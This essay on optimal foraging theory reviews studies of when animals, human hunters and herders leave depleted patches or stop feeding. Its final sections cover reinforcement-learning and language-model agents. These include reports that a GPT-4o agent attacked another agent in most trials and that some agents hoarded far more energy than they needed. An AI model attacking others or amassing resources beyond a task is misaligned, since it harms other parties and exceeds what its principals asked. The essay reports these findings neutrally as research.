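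The review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* describes how the neurons' firing grew stronger during a visit until the monkey left. When the firing reached its threshold early, the monkey left early. When the journey to a new patch was longer, the firing rose more slowly and had to reach a higher level, and both changes delay leaving. This resembles the comparison in the theorem, although recordings alone can't show that these neurons cause the monkey to leave.

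Monkeys also seem more patient when they forage than in standard tests of patience. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus macaques a foraging task and a standard test on the same days. In the standard test, a monkey chose between a smaller drink sooner and a larger one later, with delays of up to six seconds. The choices implied that a drink lost half its value after a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, depending on the monkey.

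In the foraging task, each choice to stay brought a drink after 0.6 seconds. The first drink was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller. Leaving meant 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds without a drink, after which the full amount was restored. The theorem predicted the monkeys' behavior better than the impatience measured in the first test, which implied that they would stay far too long. All four left much earlier than that. On an index where zero means a perfect prediction, the four monkeys' averages ranged from −0.19 to 0.01 under the theorem and from 0.67 to 1.07 under the impatience model, once the researchers had removed a few extreme visits. Three of the four still stayed slightly too long.

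Blanchard and Hayden suspect that animals misunderstand the standard test of patience, which would make it a poor measure. But *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that rats had similar time preferences in the two kinds of task, and that one model of impatience could explain their behavior in both. Impatience therefore remains a possible cause of overstaying, at least in rats.

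### When the experimenter ends the session

The threshold for leaving in these experiments changes with the richness of the alternatives, as expected if foragers are redirecting their effort. But these tasks can hardly show whether a forager would ever have enough. Cremer and colleagues' orchard game lasted 28 minutes however many apples a player picked, and the last apple added as much to the payment as the first. The planet games capped the bonus at $4 in the first version and $2 in the second, but a player who wanted no more gems could not finish early. Players in the second version knew from the instructions that their choices didn't affect the game's length.

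Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys had restricted access to water and stopped when they reached the daily allotment the researchers had set. As with Gancarz's thirsty rats, the end of the session doesn't show how much they wanted to drink.

The mice showed signs of other interests, sometimes exploring or grooming between ports. Webb and colleagues excluded these pauses by estimating travel time from the faster trips. The mice's stays also became shorter over each session, which the researchers suggest may be due to fatigue or satiety. Learning could also shorten stays, since people overstayed less with practice. An experimenter could separate satiety from learning by giving some mice sugar water before the session and letting every mouse decide when to stop.

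## How much of the day wild animals forage

Wild mammals spend most of the day resting or sleeping, whereas the forager in the marginal value theorem is always either feeding or travelling to its next patch. In 1990 Bunnell and Harestad compiled published time budgets, which record how animals divide up the day. On average, mammals rested or slept for 61.5% of the day, or about 14¾ hours, and foraged for 30.5%, or just over seven hours. The resting figure covers 222 species and the foraging figure 120, so they don't describe exactly the same animals.

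Sleep accounts for some of this rest, but *Time resources and laziness in animals* (Herbers, 1981) notes that many animals spend a surprising share of their active time doing nothing. Herbers suggested that these animals may work like thermostats, starting to forage when they feel hungry and stopping when they are full. This rule doesn't optimize anything, but it is good enough if the animal only has to stay alive. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane*, Herbers also objected to the assumption that animals do other important things when they aren't foraging.

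Wild animals probably spend hours not foraging because their guts are full, because foraging is dangerous, or because there are other things they must do. The importance of each reason differs between species.

### The time it takes to get full

*Predicting Herbivore Feeding Times* (Jeschke and Tollrian, 2005) argues that many plant-eaters feed until their guts are full. Most animals can eat a mouthful faster than they can digest it. Digestion continues while the animal rests or watches for predators, so an animal with a full gut loses no food by stopping.

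This gives a simple formula for feeding time. If a full gut holds g grams and food stays in it for m minutes, the gut clears g/m grams a minute. To keep up with its gut, the animal has to eat the same amount. Each gram takes b minutes to bite, chew and swallow, so the share of the day it spends feeding is

b × g/m = b/c

Here b is the handling time, and c = m/g is the digestion time, the number of minutes the gut needs for each gram.

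Yellow-bellied marmots in Montana took 0.425 minutes to eat a gram (dry weight) of food and 3.40 minutes to digest it. The formula gives 0.425/3.40, or 12.5% of the day, which is three hours. The marmots actually fed for 13.6% of the day, or about 3¼ hours.

Jeschke and Tollrian found enough data to test the formula on 19 species: 18 herbivores and a nectar-drinking hummingbird. Predicted and observed feeding times differed by an average of 27 minutes a day, and by nine minutes or less for half the species. After the researchers accounted for similarities between related species, the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.82.

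Body size made little difference to how much of the day animals spent feeding. Apart from some captive snails, the species with comparable data fed for between 11.9% and 21.3% of the day, from grasshoppers weighing less than a gram to bison weighing 636 kilograms. A bison eats and digests each gram far faster than a grasshopper does, but the ratio of eating time to digestion time is similar. These figures exclude time spent searching for food.

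Pauses between feeding bouts can be very short. In the rufous hummingbird data, a feeding bout lasted about 35 seconds and the bird needed about four minutes to digest the nectar. A bird that spends most of the day perching may therefore have stopped feeding hundreds of times, each time only until its gut had room again.

The amount of food it takes to fill an animal also changes with its needs. Jeschke and Tollrian note that mammals and birds need about twice as much energy to reach satiation when nursing young or fattening up for migration. An animal that is full at other times may therefore be eating less than its body could handle.

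### Full guts and spare time

A full gut doesn't prove that an animal had time to spare. *Funktionelle Reaktionen von Konsumenten* (Jeschke, 2002), a doctoral dissertation that includes an earlier draft of the study, lists the sources of the data. The data for 14 of the 19 species come from a single paper, whose author drew a very different conclusion from them.

*Optimal foraging and community structure* (Belovsky, 1986) studied 14 plant-eating species at the National Bison Range in Montana. In Belovsky's model, each animal chooses how much grass and how many broad-leaved plants to eat in a day, within the limits of its gut and feeding time. The share of grass in the animals' diets matched the model's prediction for energy maximizers almost perfectly (r² = 0.99), and matched its prediction for time minimizers much less well (r² = 0.50). Belovsky concluded that all 14 species were energy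 maximizers.

The marmot shows how the model works. Broad-leaved plants are much quicker for it to eat, but grass takes up less room in the gut. Belovsky's measurements imply the following:

| Marmot's goal | Grass (grams a day) | Broad-leaved plants (grams a day) | Feeding time (minutes) | Energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the minimum requirement as fast as possible | 0 | 136 | 40 | 1,625 |
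| Fill the gut as fast as possible | 0 | 405 | 117 | 4,830 |
| Get the most energy in 196 minutes | 59 | 369 | 196 | 5,045 |

The marmots fed for 196 minutes a day, and grass made up about 12% of their diet, close to the 14% in the last row. They got roughly three times the minimum energy requirement, which Belovsky set at twice the energy the body uses at rest, so they kept feeding after they had enough to survive. They seem to have spent over an hour a day on a diet that gave them only about 4% more energy than broad-leaved plants alone, unless they ate grass for some other reason.

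In both studies the marmots filled their guts, but the studies differ on whether the marmots had time to feed for longer. In Belovsky's model, an energy maximizer with a mixed diet fills its gut just as its feeding time runs out. Jeschke and Tollrian's formula will then match the observed feeding time whether or not the animal had spare time. The formula's success with these species is therefore good evidence that they fed until they were full, but not that they had time left over.

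Belovsky thought that summer heat limited how long the animals could feed. A model of their body temperature predicted feeding times well for the five species Belovsky had checked, and all 14 species fed less on hotter days. Belovsky therefore treated the observed feeding time as the maximum possible, which assumes that the animals had no spare time. Jeschke and Tollrian reply that animals may drop unnecessary activity on hot days, and that herbivores with restricted access to food can compensate by feeding more intensively. However, they accept that some animals may have enough time to fill their guts but not enough to find the best food.

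Other feeding trials support the idea that the gut often limits how much energy an animal can gain in a day. *On the Scale Dependence of Foraging in Terrestrial Herbivores* (Fryxell, Fortin and Wilmshurst, 2001) describes experiments with Thomson's gazelles from the Serengeti. Eating speed limited the gazelles' daily energy gain only on the shortest grass they commonly encountered. On taller grass, which is harder to digest, the limit was how fast the gut could process it. Studies of bison and wapiti, a large North American deer, found the same pattern.

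### Carnivores that kill more than they need

Meat varies less in quality than plants do, so a predator with a full gut has probably also eaten nutritious food. This makes carnivores a better test than herbivores of whether animals have time to spare. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are "full and lazy"*, reasoned that a predator has spare time once it can find and eat an item faster than its gut can digest one.

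Red knots, shorebirds that eat mussels, illustrate the calculation. A knot needs about 0.6 seconds to handle a mussel and 30 seconds to digest it. At 13 mussels per square metre, finding and eating one takes about as long as digesting it. At 100, finding and eating one takes about four seconds, and the bird spends most of its time waiting for food to digest. Natural densities range from 10 to 5,000 mussels per square metre. Knots can therefore fill up with time to spare in many places, although Jeschke did not know how often they feed at such densities.

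Jeschke also compared how much prey 16 species of wild birds and mammals killed with how much they needed. The needs were estimates, based on the energy such animals use in the wild plus an allowance for growth and reproduction. Averaged across species, the results were:

| Prey killed, compared with estimated need | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Too little | 12% |
| Within 10% of need | 27% |
| Over 10% more than needed | 61% |

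The predators therefore met their needs in an average of 88% of cases, with every species counted equally. Wolves fell short in only one of 38 cases, while Arctic skuas, which are seabirds, fell short in both of theirs.

Jeschke argues that these results suggest carnivores often eat their fill and have time left over. An animal that has time to fill its gut might still lack time for other things, such as finding a mate. Jeschke considers this unlikely when the animal kills more than it needs, since it could have spent some of its hunting time on those other things.

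But the same surplus is evidence against the idea that predators stop hunting when they have enough. A predator with a fixed quota should kill about as much as it needs, and only 27% of cases did. The predators might have stored the surplus as body fat, which would suggest that they wanted more than their immediate needs. Or scavengers may have taken it, so that predators had to kill more than they needed just to eat enough. Jeschke's figures can't separate these possibilities because they measure how much the predators killed, not how much they ate.

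Lions provide more direct evidence. Jeschke quotes Van Orsdol's 1986 study in Uganda, which found that the amount lions ate did not appear to depend on how much prey was available. One pride with superabundant prey ate only slightly more than another pride. These lions seem to have reached a limit, either in how much their guts could handle or in how much they wanted to eat.

Larger or faster guts would let animals feed for more of the day. The biologist E. O. Wilson's principle of stringency, published in 1975, may explain why animals haven't evolved them. Wilson proposed that animals' use of time and energy evolves to suit their hardest periods, such as a severe winter or the weeks when they are raising young. A large gut takes energy to maintain, and an animal can't fill it when food is scarce. Many vertebrates can enlarge their guts by 20–40% within days, but food supplies can change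 far more than that. An animal suited to hard times therefore has time to spare in better ones. Female willow flycatchers, for instance, had an estimated 12½ spare hours a day before nesting, but only five while building the nest and six while feeding nestlings. Jeschke concedes that the principle ignores fat and stored food, which an animal could build up in good times and use in bad ones.

### Fish with room for more

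Predatory fish seem to have guts sized for days when food is plentiful. *Excess digestive capacity in predators reflects a life of feast and famine* (Armstrong and Schindler, 2011) compiled 639 estimates of how much wild fish eat compared with the most they can digest, from 66 populations of 38 species. The median population ate 43% of its maximum, so a typical fish could have digested about 2.3 times as much as it ate.

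The estimates for these fish come from models, not from watching them eat. The models calculate how much a fish must have eaten to grow as much as it did, given its diet and the water temperature. Each estimate covers about seven months on average, so it shows how much a fish ate overall but not how its meals varied from day to day.

Armstrong and Schindler used a simulation to explore why a fish would maintain so much spare digestive capacity. In it, a larger gut lets the fish eat more when prey is plentiful but uses energy every day. The spare capacity gave a net benefit only if the food supply varied enormously. With that much variation, the median population would spend between 18% and 53% of its days eating less than it needs to maintain itself. Earlier reviews had concluded that lizards, fish, birds and mammals rarely run short of energy, but Armstrong and Schindler suspect the reviews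 underestimated how much energy balance varies from day to day.

The results suggest that fish eat much more than their average intake when they can. A fish that always stopped at its average would have little use for over half of its digestive capacity. Fish can turn the surplus from a good day into fat or growth, and the fish in these studies grow throughout their lives. A fish that stops feeding on an ordinary day may still have room for more but have run out of prey or safe opportunities to hunt.

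This conflicts less with Jeschke's results than it seems, because an animal's needs can be far below its capacity. A fish needs about 20% of its maximum intake to maintain itself, so one that averages 43% eats about twice what it needs. Over a season it would look well fed, even if it went hungry on many days.

Armstrong and Schindler point out that animals can also store energy outside their bodies. Many small birds and mammals hoard food when it is plentiful, so they can keep gathering after they are full and may not need a large digestive capacity.

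### Time minimizing in grazing animals

Researchers can use grazing animals to tell time minimizers from energy maximizers. In Bergman and colleagues' mowing experiment, bison behaved like time minimizers. They preferred tall sedge, which they could eat quickly, to short sedge, which would have given them more energy over the day.

Other grazers have behaved differently. Fryxell and colleagues describe a similar experiment with wapiti, which they calculated would gain the most energy per day from patches with 100–110 grams of grass per square metre. The researchers provided patches with 80 to 300 grams, and the wapiti made most use of those closest to that range. A separate team in Norway found much the same in red deer. In controlled trials, cattle preferred patches that gave them energy fastest at that moment, but in field observations their choices fitted long-term energy gain better.

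Fryxell and colleagues write that they have no idea why bison differ from wapiti, but they speculate that bison may lose more by missing social activity, or that competition within large herds may affect how they feed. They also describe the bison's behaviour as maximizing the short-term rate of energy gain. A bison might do this to finish early and use the time for something else, or it might respond only to how fast it is getting food now, with no tendency to stop once it has enough.

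The patches that bison choose can't separate these explanations, so the length of their feeding day matters too. Bergman and colleagues cite the grazing times of free-ranging bison in support. The thesis *Behavioural responses to resource availability by northern ungulates* reports that the bison in their own experiment were captive, which makes the free-ranging data especially important. However, Belovsky's bison fed for 178 minutes a day, and the measurements imply that they could have met their minimum requirement in about 60.

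These results depend heavily on how much energy researchers assume a bison needs. If bison need more than twice the energy they use at rest, a time minimizer would have to feed for more than an hour and could be hard to distinguish from an animal that feeds until it is full. The best choice may also change with circumstances. *Temporal dynamics in the foraging decisions of large herbivores* (Fortin, Merkle and colleagues, 2015) uses free-ranging bison to show that the choices a model predicts can vary strongly with its currency, options and constraints.

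Pronghorn antelope provide clearer evidence that animals cut their feeding short to do something else. Belovsky watched them at the National Bison Range during the September mating season, when dominant males spend much of their time driving rivals away from their females. A time minimizer would have fed for 69 minutes a day. The actual times were:

| Pronghorn | Minutes feeding per day |
|---|---|
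| Females and males that weren't breeding | 218 |
| Subordinate breeding males | 177 |
| Dominant breeding males | 84 |

Belovsky's sample included only five dominant males and 11 subordinate ones, and the subordinate males varied widely. But the dominant males fed for well under half as long as females living in the same place at the same time of year. In terms of Brown's quitting rule, each minute of feeding had a high missed opportunity cost for a dominant male because he could have spent it guarding females.

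### Gerbils with extra seeds

Adding food to a habitat tests more directly what an animal does when food becomes easy to get. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, extra food led Kotler's gerbils to gather more seeds in less time. A forager would behave this way if it valued each additional seed less as it got fuller.

*Apprehension and time allocation in gerbils* (2004) reports how large such effects can be in Allenby's gerbils, one of the two species Kotler had tested. When the researchers provided extra millet, the gerbils' total harvest was about 4.6 times as large, but they took only 19.3% fewer seeds from the trays. If they had wanted only their usual amount of food, they could have taken it from the extra millet and ignored the trays.

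Like the bobwhites surrounded by corn, these gerbils may have left the trays to gather the extra food. The shorter foraging time in Kotler's earlier experiment is therefore stronger evidence that extra food made gerbils stop foraging. Gerbils can also store seeds, so a larger harvest may partly reflect how much they were willing to store rather than how much they ate.

Danger gave the gerbils another reason to stop. In the 2004 experiment, they harvested 17.4% fewer seeds when barn owls were present and 25.8% fewer in the open than under bushes. The researchers inferred from how selectively the gerbils used trays with different seed distributions that extra food made them more watchful, especially in the open. A well-fed animal has more to lose by being killed, so it has a further reason to stop sooner.

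More food can outweigh the danger. In *The costs of apprehensive foraging* (2002), researchers divided enclosures into two parts and made one riskier with either owl flights or artificial moonlight. As they added seeds to the riskier part, the gerbils gradually moved their foraging back there. The gerbils foraged equally in both parts when the researchers added about 4–6 grams of seed per gerbil per hectare each night to offset the owls, or 4–8.5 grams to offset the moonlight. They had been avoiding food they still wanted because of the risk.

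## Whether people who leave depleted grounds are sparing them

People who live by hunting, herding or shifting cultivation often leave a place before they have used it up, which gives the land time to recover. The marginal value theorem predicts that they would leave early even if they only wanted the most food for their time. Many writers have taken early departure as a sign that such people deliberately protect their resources, but anthropologists need a way to tell this restraint from efficiency.

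### What counts as conservation

Foraging theory assumes that hunters maximize their short-term rate of harvest, so the anthropologist Michael Alvard counted behaviour as conservation only if a hunter accepts a loss now in exchange for sustainable harvests later. Passing up an easy kill so that the animal can breed meets this definition, but leaving one valley because the next has more game doesn't, because the hunter gains by leaving.

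Smith and Wishnie (2000), in *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, argue that accepting a loss is the wrong test of conservation. Hunters may accept a loss for some other reason, such as avoiding enemies or waiting for prey to gather in larger numbers. Some protective practices also involve no extra loss, such as ploughing across a slope instead of down it. Smith and Wishnie propose instead that a practice counts as conservation if it prevents or reduces damage to a resource, species or habitat and is designed to do so.

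They would count a custom as "designed" if it had spread because the groups that followed it did better, even when people followed it to please spirits. But they think customs rarely spread this way, because the benefits of conservation come late and often go equally to neighbours who ignore the custom.

The design criterion excludes people who do little damage only because they are few or have simple tools. The !Kung San of southern Africa, for example, killed less than 1% of the local large herbivores by weight, although the herds could have sustained a harvest of 10–20%. Smith and Wishnie think it more likely that the !Kung hunted so little because their weapons brought in too little to make more hunting worthwhile than because they were protecting the game, as one anthropologist had suggested.

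It also excludes people who take only what they need. Smith and Wishnie discuss a Koyukon woman in Alaska who explained that her people don't kill animals without a reason, because at times they have to kill whatever they can find. A forager with a fixed quota would behave the same way, and would hunt hardest when game was scarce and most needed protection. So people can limit how much they take without trying to spare the resource.

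### Piro hunters and vulnerable prey

In a 1993 study, Alvard tested whether the Piro, who hunt for food in the Peruvian Amazon, gave up meat to conserve game. He compared the species that hunters came across with those they pursued. Hunters who wanted to conserve game would pass up species that are easily overhunted, while foraging theory predicts that hunters will pursue any animal that raises their overall rate of return. The Piro did not spare the vulnerable species.

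A 1994 study examined where the Piro hunted. Prey was scarce around their village, and they spent more time in places with higher returns. Hunters would do this whether they were resting the depleted area or just hunting efficiently. The better test was what they did when they met an animal in the depleted area anyway, for instance on the way to somewhere better. A hunter who wanted the area to recover would let the animal go, and the Piro didn't. This is good evidence that they hunted elsewhere because the returns were better there.

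Other tropical hunters behave similarly. Smith and Wishnie report that hunters in detailed observational studies readily killed females and animals in their prime, and often hunted more when game declined. Research on small-scale fishing in the Solomon Islands had similar results.

A sustainable harvest doesn't show that hunters are restraining themselves. In *The sustainability of subsistence hunting in the neotropics*, Alvard, Robinson and colleagues (1997) estimated how many animals the Piro and the neighbouring Machiguenga killed per square kilometre each year, and compared the figures with estimates of what the animal populations could sustain. Alvard reports in *Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the neotropics* that the Piro village had 250 people, was growing by 4.7% a year and used shotguns, while the Machiguenga village had 100 people, was growing by 1.2% a year and used bows.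 If the Machiguenga took less, that wouldn't show restraint, because there were fewer of them and their weapons were weaker.

### When Batek camps move

Venkataraman, Kraft and colleagues (2017), in *Hunter-Gatherer Residential Mobility and the Marginal Value of Rainforest Patches*, applied the theorem to whole camps of Batek, nomadic hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of Peninsular Malaysia. In 1975 and 1976 the anthropologists Kirk and Karen Endicott weighed what the Batek brought back to camp, covering 93 days and 11 camps. The Batek hunted game, dug up tubers and collected rattan, a climbing palm that they traded for food. Their stays in each camp averaged about eight days and ranged from three days to more than three weeks.

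Venkataraman and colleagues treated each camp and the forest around it as a patch. For each type of resource, they converted the daily harvests to calories and fitted a curve to the running total. They calculated the average return across all the camps, counting the time spent moving. The average was about 1,320 kilocalories per person per day for wild food, and about 3,760 with rattan included. They used the curves and averages to predict when each camp should move. Most journeys took no more than a few hours, but packing up and building new huts took about another three and a half hours.

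The Batek's actual stays fitted the predictions well, although they used long discussion and argument to decide when to move. This is evidence against one kind of restraint, giving up food to protect the forest, because that should have made them leave earlier than predicted.

As with animals, the fit doesn't show whether the Batek would ever have had enough. This is also hard to judge because Venkataraman and colleagues assumed that a food was scarce on any day when nobody brought it back, whether people had searched and failed or hadn't looked. A day off because everyone had plenty would therefore be counted as a day when food was scarce, and several such days would flatten the curve just as depletion does. Records of how long people searched each day would help to separate the two.

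### When good grounds become scarce

While fresh ground is plentiful, efficient foragers and deliberate conservers may have much the same effect on the land. Smith and Wishnie argue that their effects differ when resources come under pressure, because foragers with fewer good alternatives stay longer in each patch and deplete it further.

When resources decline, foragers leave less in each patch, but whether they stay longer depends on the kind of decline. In the original habitat of 100-unit patches and five-minute journeys, the best forager leaves 42 units in each patch. If many patches disappear and journeys lengthen to 20 minutes, it stays longer and leaves only 22. If every patch instead shrinks to 50 units, it stays as long as before, still takes 58% of the food, and leaves 21 units. A community that wanted to keep 42 units in each patch for regrowth would take only eight from each of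 the smaller ones.

Fresh ground can also be out of reach because moving is expensive. *Pastoralists as Optimal Foragers* (Robinson, Kerven and colleagues, 2016) studies herders in Kazakhstan's Moiynkum desert. The number of livestock in Kazakhstan fell by 75% with the end of the Soviet Union, and these herders retreated to their villages, but later began moving back to the desert wells. Livestock graze within about six kilometres of a well, so each well and its pasture can be treated as a patch. The researchers surveyed livestock owners in 2003 and 2012, and used satellite images to measure how green the land was around each well.

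The land of three former state farms contained 130 wells with buildings. Herders used 26 of them in 2002–03 and 37 in 2011–14. The land near the wells they used in both periods was heavily grazed, although many other wells were unused. Some herders stayed long after the vegetation fell below the average for the area.

Herders who moved had to repair wells, houses and barns at the new site and make repeated trips for supplies and family visits. In 2003 the occupied wells averaged 37 kilometres from the main village and the empty ones 50 kilometres. By 2012 both averages were about 47 kilometres. Meat prices had risen, herders had become wealthier, and they were choosing wells with more vegetation and better water.

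Robinson and colleagues conclude that the herders didn't follow the theorem in its classical form. But the failed predictions were based on moving being cheap, and the theorem predicts longer stays when moving is expensive. The researchers measured vegetation, not the herders' profits, so their results can't show whether staying was a mistake.

The same study shows that a move to fresh ground is poor evidence of whether the total number of animals is growing or shrinking. Some herders were leaving depleted wells for better ones while the number of sheep and goats in the area roughly doubled between 2003 and 2012.

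### What restraint depends on

Some communities do restrain themselves. On the Polynesian island of Tikopia, chiefs controlled the use of the reef and lagoon, and the islanders limited their own numbers through celibacy, contraception, abortion, infanticide and forced emigration. Smith and Wishnie consider this one of the few well-documented cases of people limiting their population to match their resources, and consumption stayed sustainable for many centuries. But the islanders developed this system only after early settlers had cleared much of the forest and at least six species of bird had disappeared. They also lived on a small island and couldn't simply move on to the next patch.

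Smith and Wishnie expect conservation mainly where a community can keep outsiders away, the resource stays in one place and renews quickly, and the community is small and stable enough to watch its members and punish those who take too much. Without such controls, a hunter who spares an animal may only be leaving it for someone else. Long-lived systems for sharing pastures, forests and fisheries almost always include monitoring and punishment. Smith and Wishnie point out that these measures would be unnecessary if members had no wish to take more than their share.

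The future harvest must also be worth waiting for. If a whale population grows by 3% a year and invested money earns 5%, a whaling company would make more by catching the whales now and investing the proceeds than by leaving them to breed. Smith and Wishnie also expect less conservation where people can easily move their activities elsewhere. So easy movement, which makes a forager leave each patch sooner, also gives it less reason to protect any patch.

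It can be hard to identify restraint even where hunters have their own territories, as with the Waswanipi Cree of Canada, who rotate their hunting among different areas. Smith argued in 1983 that the search for better returns could explain this rotation, and the anthropologist Harvey Feit replied with more detailed evidence that the Cree were managing moose and beaver. Smith and Wishnie accept that restraint could benefit hunters who can be sure that nobody else will hunt on their land. They add that missionaries and explorers in the 17th and 18th centuries described much more mobile and opportunistic hunting, so any management may be fairly recent.

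Rules about hunting can have different purposes. The Cheyenne of the North American Plains appointed police to stop anyone from starting the summer bison hunt early, and punished offenders with public beatings. The purpose was to keep the herd together so that everyone could hunt it. According to *Church Taboos and Cultural Change in Indigenous Amazonia* (Luzar, Silvius and Fragoso, 2012), many Amazonian taboos on game meat concern health, and apply especially to children, menstruating women and the parents of newborns. Such taboos may also protect game, as some scholars argue, but a taboo that stops some members of a household from eating an animal may not stop anyone from hunting it.

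Deliberate restraint seems uncommon, at least when people harvest animals. In a survey of 122 societies that Smith and Wishnie cite, only 5% of the cases included even a statement that people held back when harvesting. People in some of the other cases may have held back without an anthropologist recording it. Most of the clearer cases Smith and Wishnie found involve plants or habitats, which are easier to control than large game that moves between territories.

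### Leaving early and taking less

People who deliberately leave each ground early may still take almost as much in total. In the original habitat, a forager that stays in each patch for 40% less than the optimal time leaves 60 units there instead of 42. But it also visits more patches, so its daily total falls by only about 6.5%.

A forager can also take less overall while nearly emptying each patch it visits. One that needs 500 units a day and stays half an hour in each patch leaves little behind, but it uses only five or six patches and takes about a quarter as much as the rate maximizer.

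Leaving a ground and limiting the total harvest are separate behaviours that need separate evidence. To find out whether the Piro or the Kazakh herders limit their total harvest, a researcher would have to measure everything they take and see whether the total levels off when better weapons, cheaper transport or new land would let them take more.

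## What artificial agents do in patch and stopping tasks

The designer of an artificial agent decides what earns it a reward, so a researcher can work out from the task whether the agent could ever gain by stopping. Anthropologists studying Piro hunters or Kazakh herders can only infer this from behaviour. In the best-known patch tasks for artificial agents, the agent never gains by stopping.

### Agents that learn to leave

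Most earlier computer models of foraging gave the forager a fixed rule for leaving. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show that agents can learn to leave patches adaptively through deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward.

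Each agent moved around a flat simulated world, 32 metres across, with two patches. Each step inside a patch brought a reward, which shrank by about 1% with every step, and steps outside brought nothing. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. A patch darkened as its reward shrank, so the agent could see how depleted it was. The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each and then tested them with the patches 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres apart.

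On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps, when the reward had fallen to about 30% of its initial level, and took about 58 steps to reach the other patch. They stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the patches. The theorem also predicts longer stays when patches are farther apart.

The agents also overstayed, by an average of 15.8 steps. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving time from the average reward each agent actually collected. This is a lenient standard, because an agent that wastes time lowers its average, which makes its calculated best leaving time later.

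Temporal discounting explains most of the overstaying. The training method gives less weight to rewards further in the future, which makes travelling to another patch seem less worthwhile. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value, a reward 58 steps away counts for only 56% of its full value, and the best stay in this world rises from about 91 steps to about 118. When the researchers allowed for the discounting they had built into each agent, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, too small to distinguish from zero. Agents that discounted less also came closer to the theorem's prediction, although there were only three agents at each setting. The role of discounting in overstaying is much clearer in these agents than in animals, whose impatience biologists have to guess from behaviour.

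The small average error combines mistakes in opposite directions. Even after the correction for discounting, the agents stayed too long when the patches were six or eight metres apart and left too early when the patches were 12 metres apart. Gancarz's rats made similar mistakes, adjusting too little to the length of the journey.

The researchers also examined activity inside the trained networks. In one agent, some units became steadily more active during a visit, and their activity rose faster on visits that ended early, much like the neurons that Hayden and colleagues recorded in monkeys. When the patches were further apart, the activity rose further before the agent left. In monkeys, greater distance between patches also makes the activity rise more slowly, but the researchers found no clear sign of that in the agent. Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance doesn't prove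 that agents or animals decide to leave by building up activity to a threshold.

### Agents that can predict what comes next

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared three learning methods in a two-dimensional version of the task. DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will see and earn after each action, and uses it to practise on imagined sequences of events. PPO and R2D2 learn by trial and error without a world model.

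The patches were between three and nine squares apart, so the optimal stay ranged from about 24 to about 40 steps. DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's prediction on all four maps but overstayed on at least three. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task. PPO overstayed badly, and its stays were longest on the map with the shortest optimal stay.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict the future, more than reward maximization alone, produces good decisions about when to leave. Wispinski's agents make this doubtful, because they had no world model and still stayed for close to the optimal time after accounting for discounting. However, they trained for 80 times as many steps as Fonseca's agents, so a world model may mainly help an agent learn faster. Fonseca and colleagues also didn't tune the settings of any method, which may have hurt the performance of the two weaker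 ones.

Discounting explains little of DreamerV2's overstaying. The agent valued a reward 0.5% less for each step of delay, but with such short journeys between patches, this lengthens the best stay by less than two steps. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the agent's limited view of its surroundings and the randomness in its actions may have contributed.

None of these agents could have gained from stopping altogether. Every step in a patch brought some reward, a step anywhere else brought none, and moving carried no penalty. The best policy was to keep collecting until the experimenter ended the episode. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn to redirect its effort at about the right time, but they could not have shown whether an agent would stop once it had enough.

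### Agents with needs to meet

An agent has more reason to pause when its reward depends on meeting a need. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated foragers wasted any food that took them above a maximum level of satiety. Agents that could sense their satiety spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents that couldn't, and when nearly full, they often waited in front of food before eating it, apparently to avoid wasting part of it.

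Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a larger world called ForageWorld, in which agents look for cows to eat, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. The reward at each step is

reward = 0.1 × (1 + health + food + drink + energy)

where each of the four terms is 1 if the agent's level is above half the maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four levels above half earns 0.5 a step, and one that is short of food earns 0.3. Filling up beyond half earns nothing extra.

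The trained agents ate only about once every 95 steps and slept about 26% of the time. They could benefit from pausing their gathering, because sleep restored energy and surplus food brought no immediate reward. But a surplus still protected them against later shortages, and the number of cows was limited, so the low rate of eating doesn't by itself show that the agents had had enough. A better test would be to add cows and see whether the agents ate more or spent less time looking for food, as Kotler did with gerbils and seeds.

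### Language models with no stated goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in charge of agents in a simulated world with energy to collect. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and stepping onto an energy source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions explained these rules but didn't give the agents a goal, such as surviving or collecting energy.

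Some agents collected far more than they needed. A GPT-4.1 agent alone in its environment reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. In a larger simulation, agents could reproduce up to a population limit of 60. Once the population reached that limit and energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

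Stopping could save energy here, since an agent with 300 units could stay still for 300 steps. But the task had no score, so there is no basis for judging whether the agents that settled did better or worse than those that kept moving. Masumori and Ikegami describe the settled agents as satisficing. Of the agents in these experiments, the settled ones came closest to stopping without a designer's reward for doing so.

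The difference between the two models may depend on the wording of the instructions. In a separate test, two agents met with little energy left and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

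### Taking more than a task needs

Language models can go past a target even when the task penalizes them for it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a level near a target for 100 steps. The level fell by an average of one unit a step, and the model chose how much to add. Each unit added earned one point, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points a step for every unit of the difference. At 12 units above the target it lost 120 points a step, so its best choice was to add nothing until the level came down.

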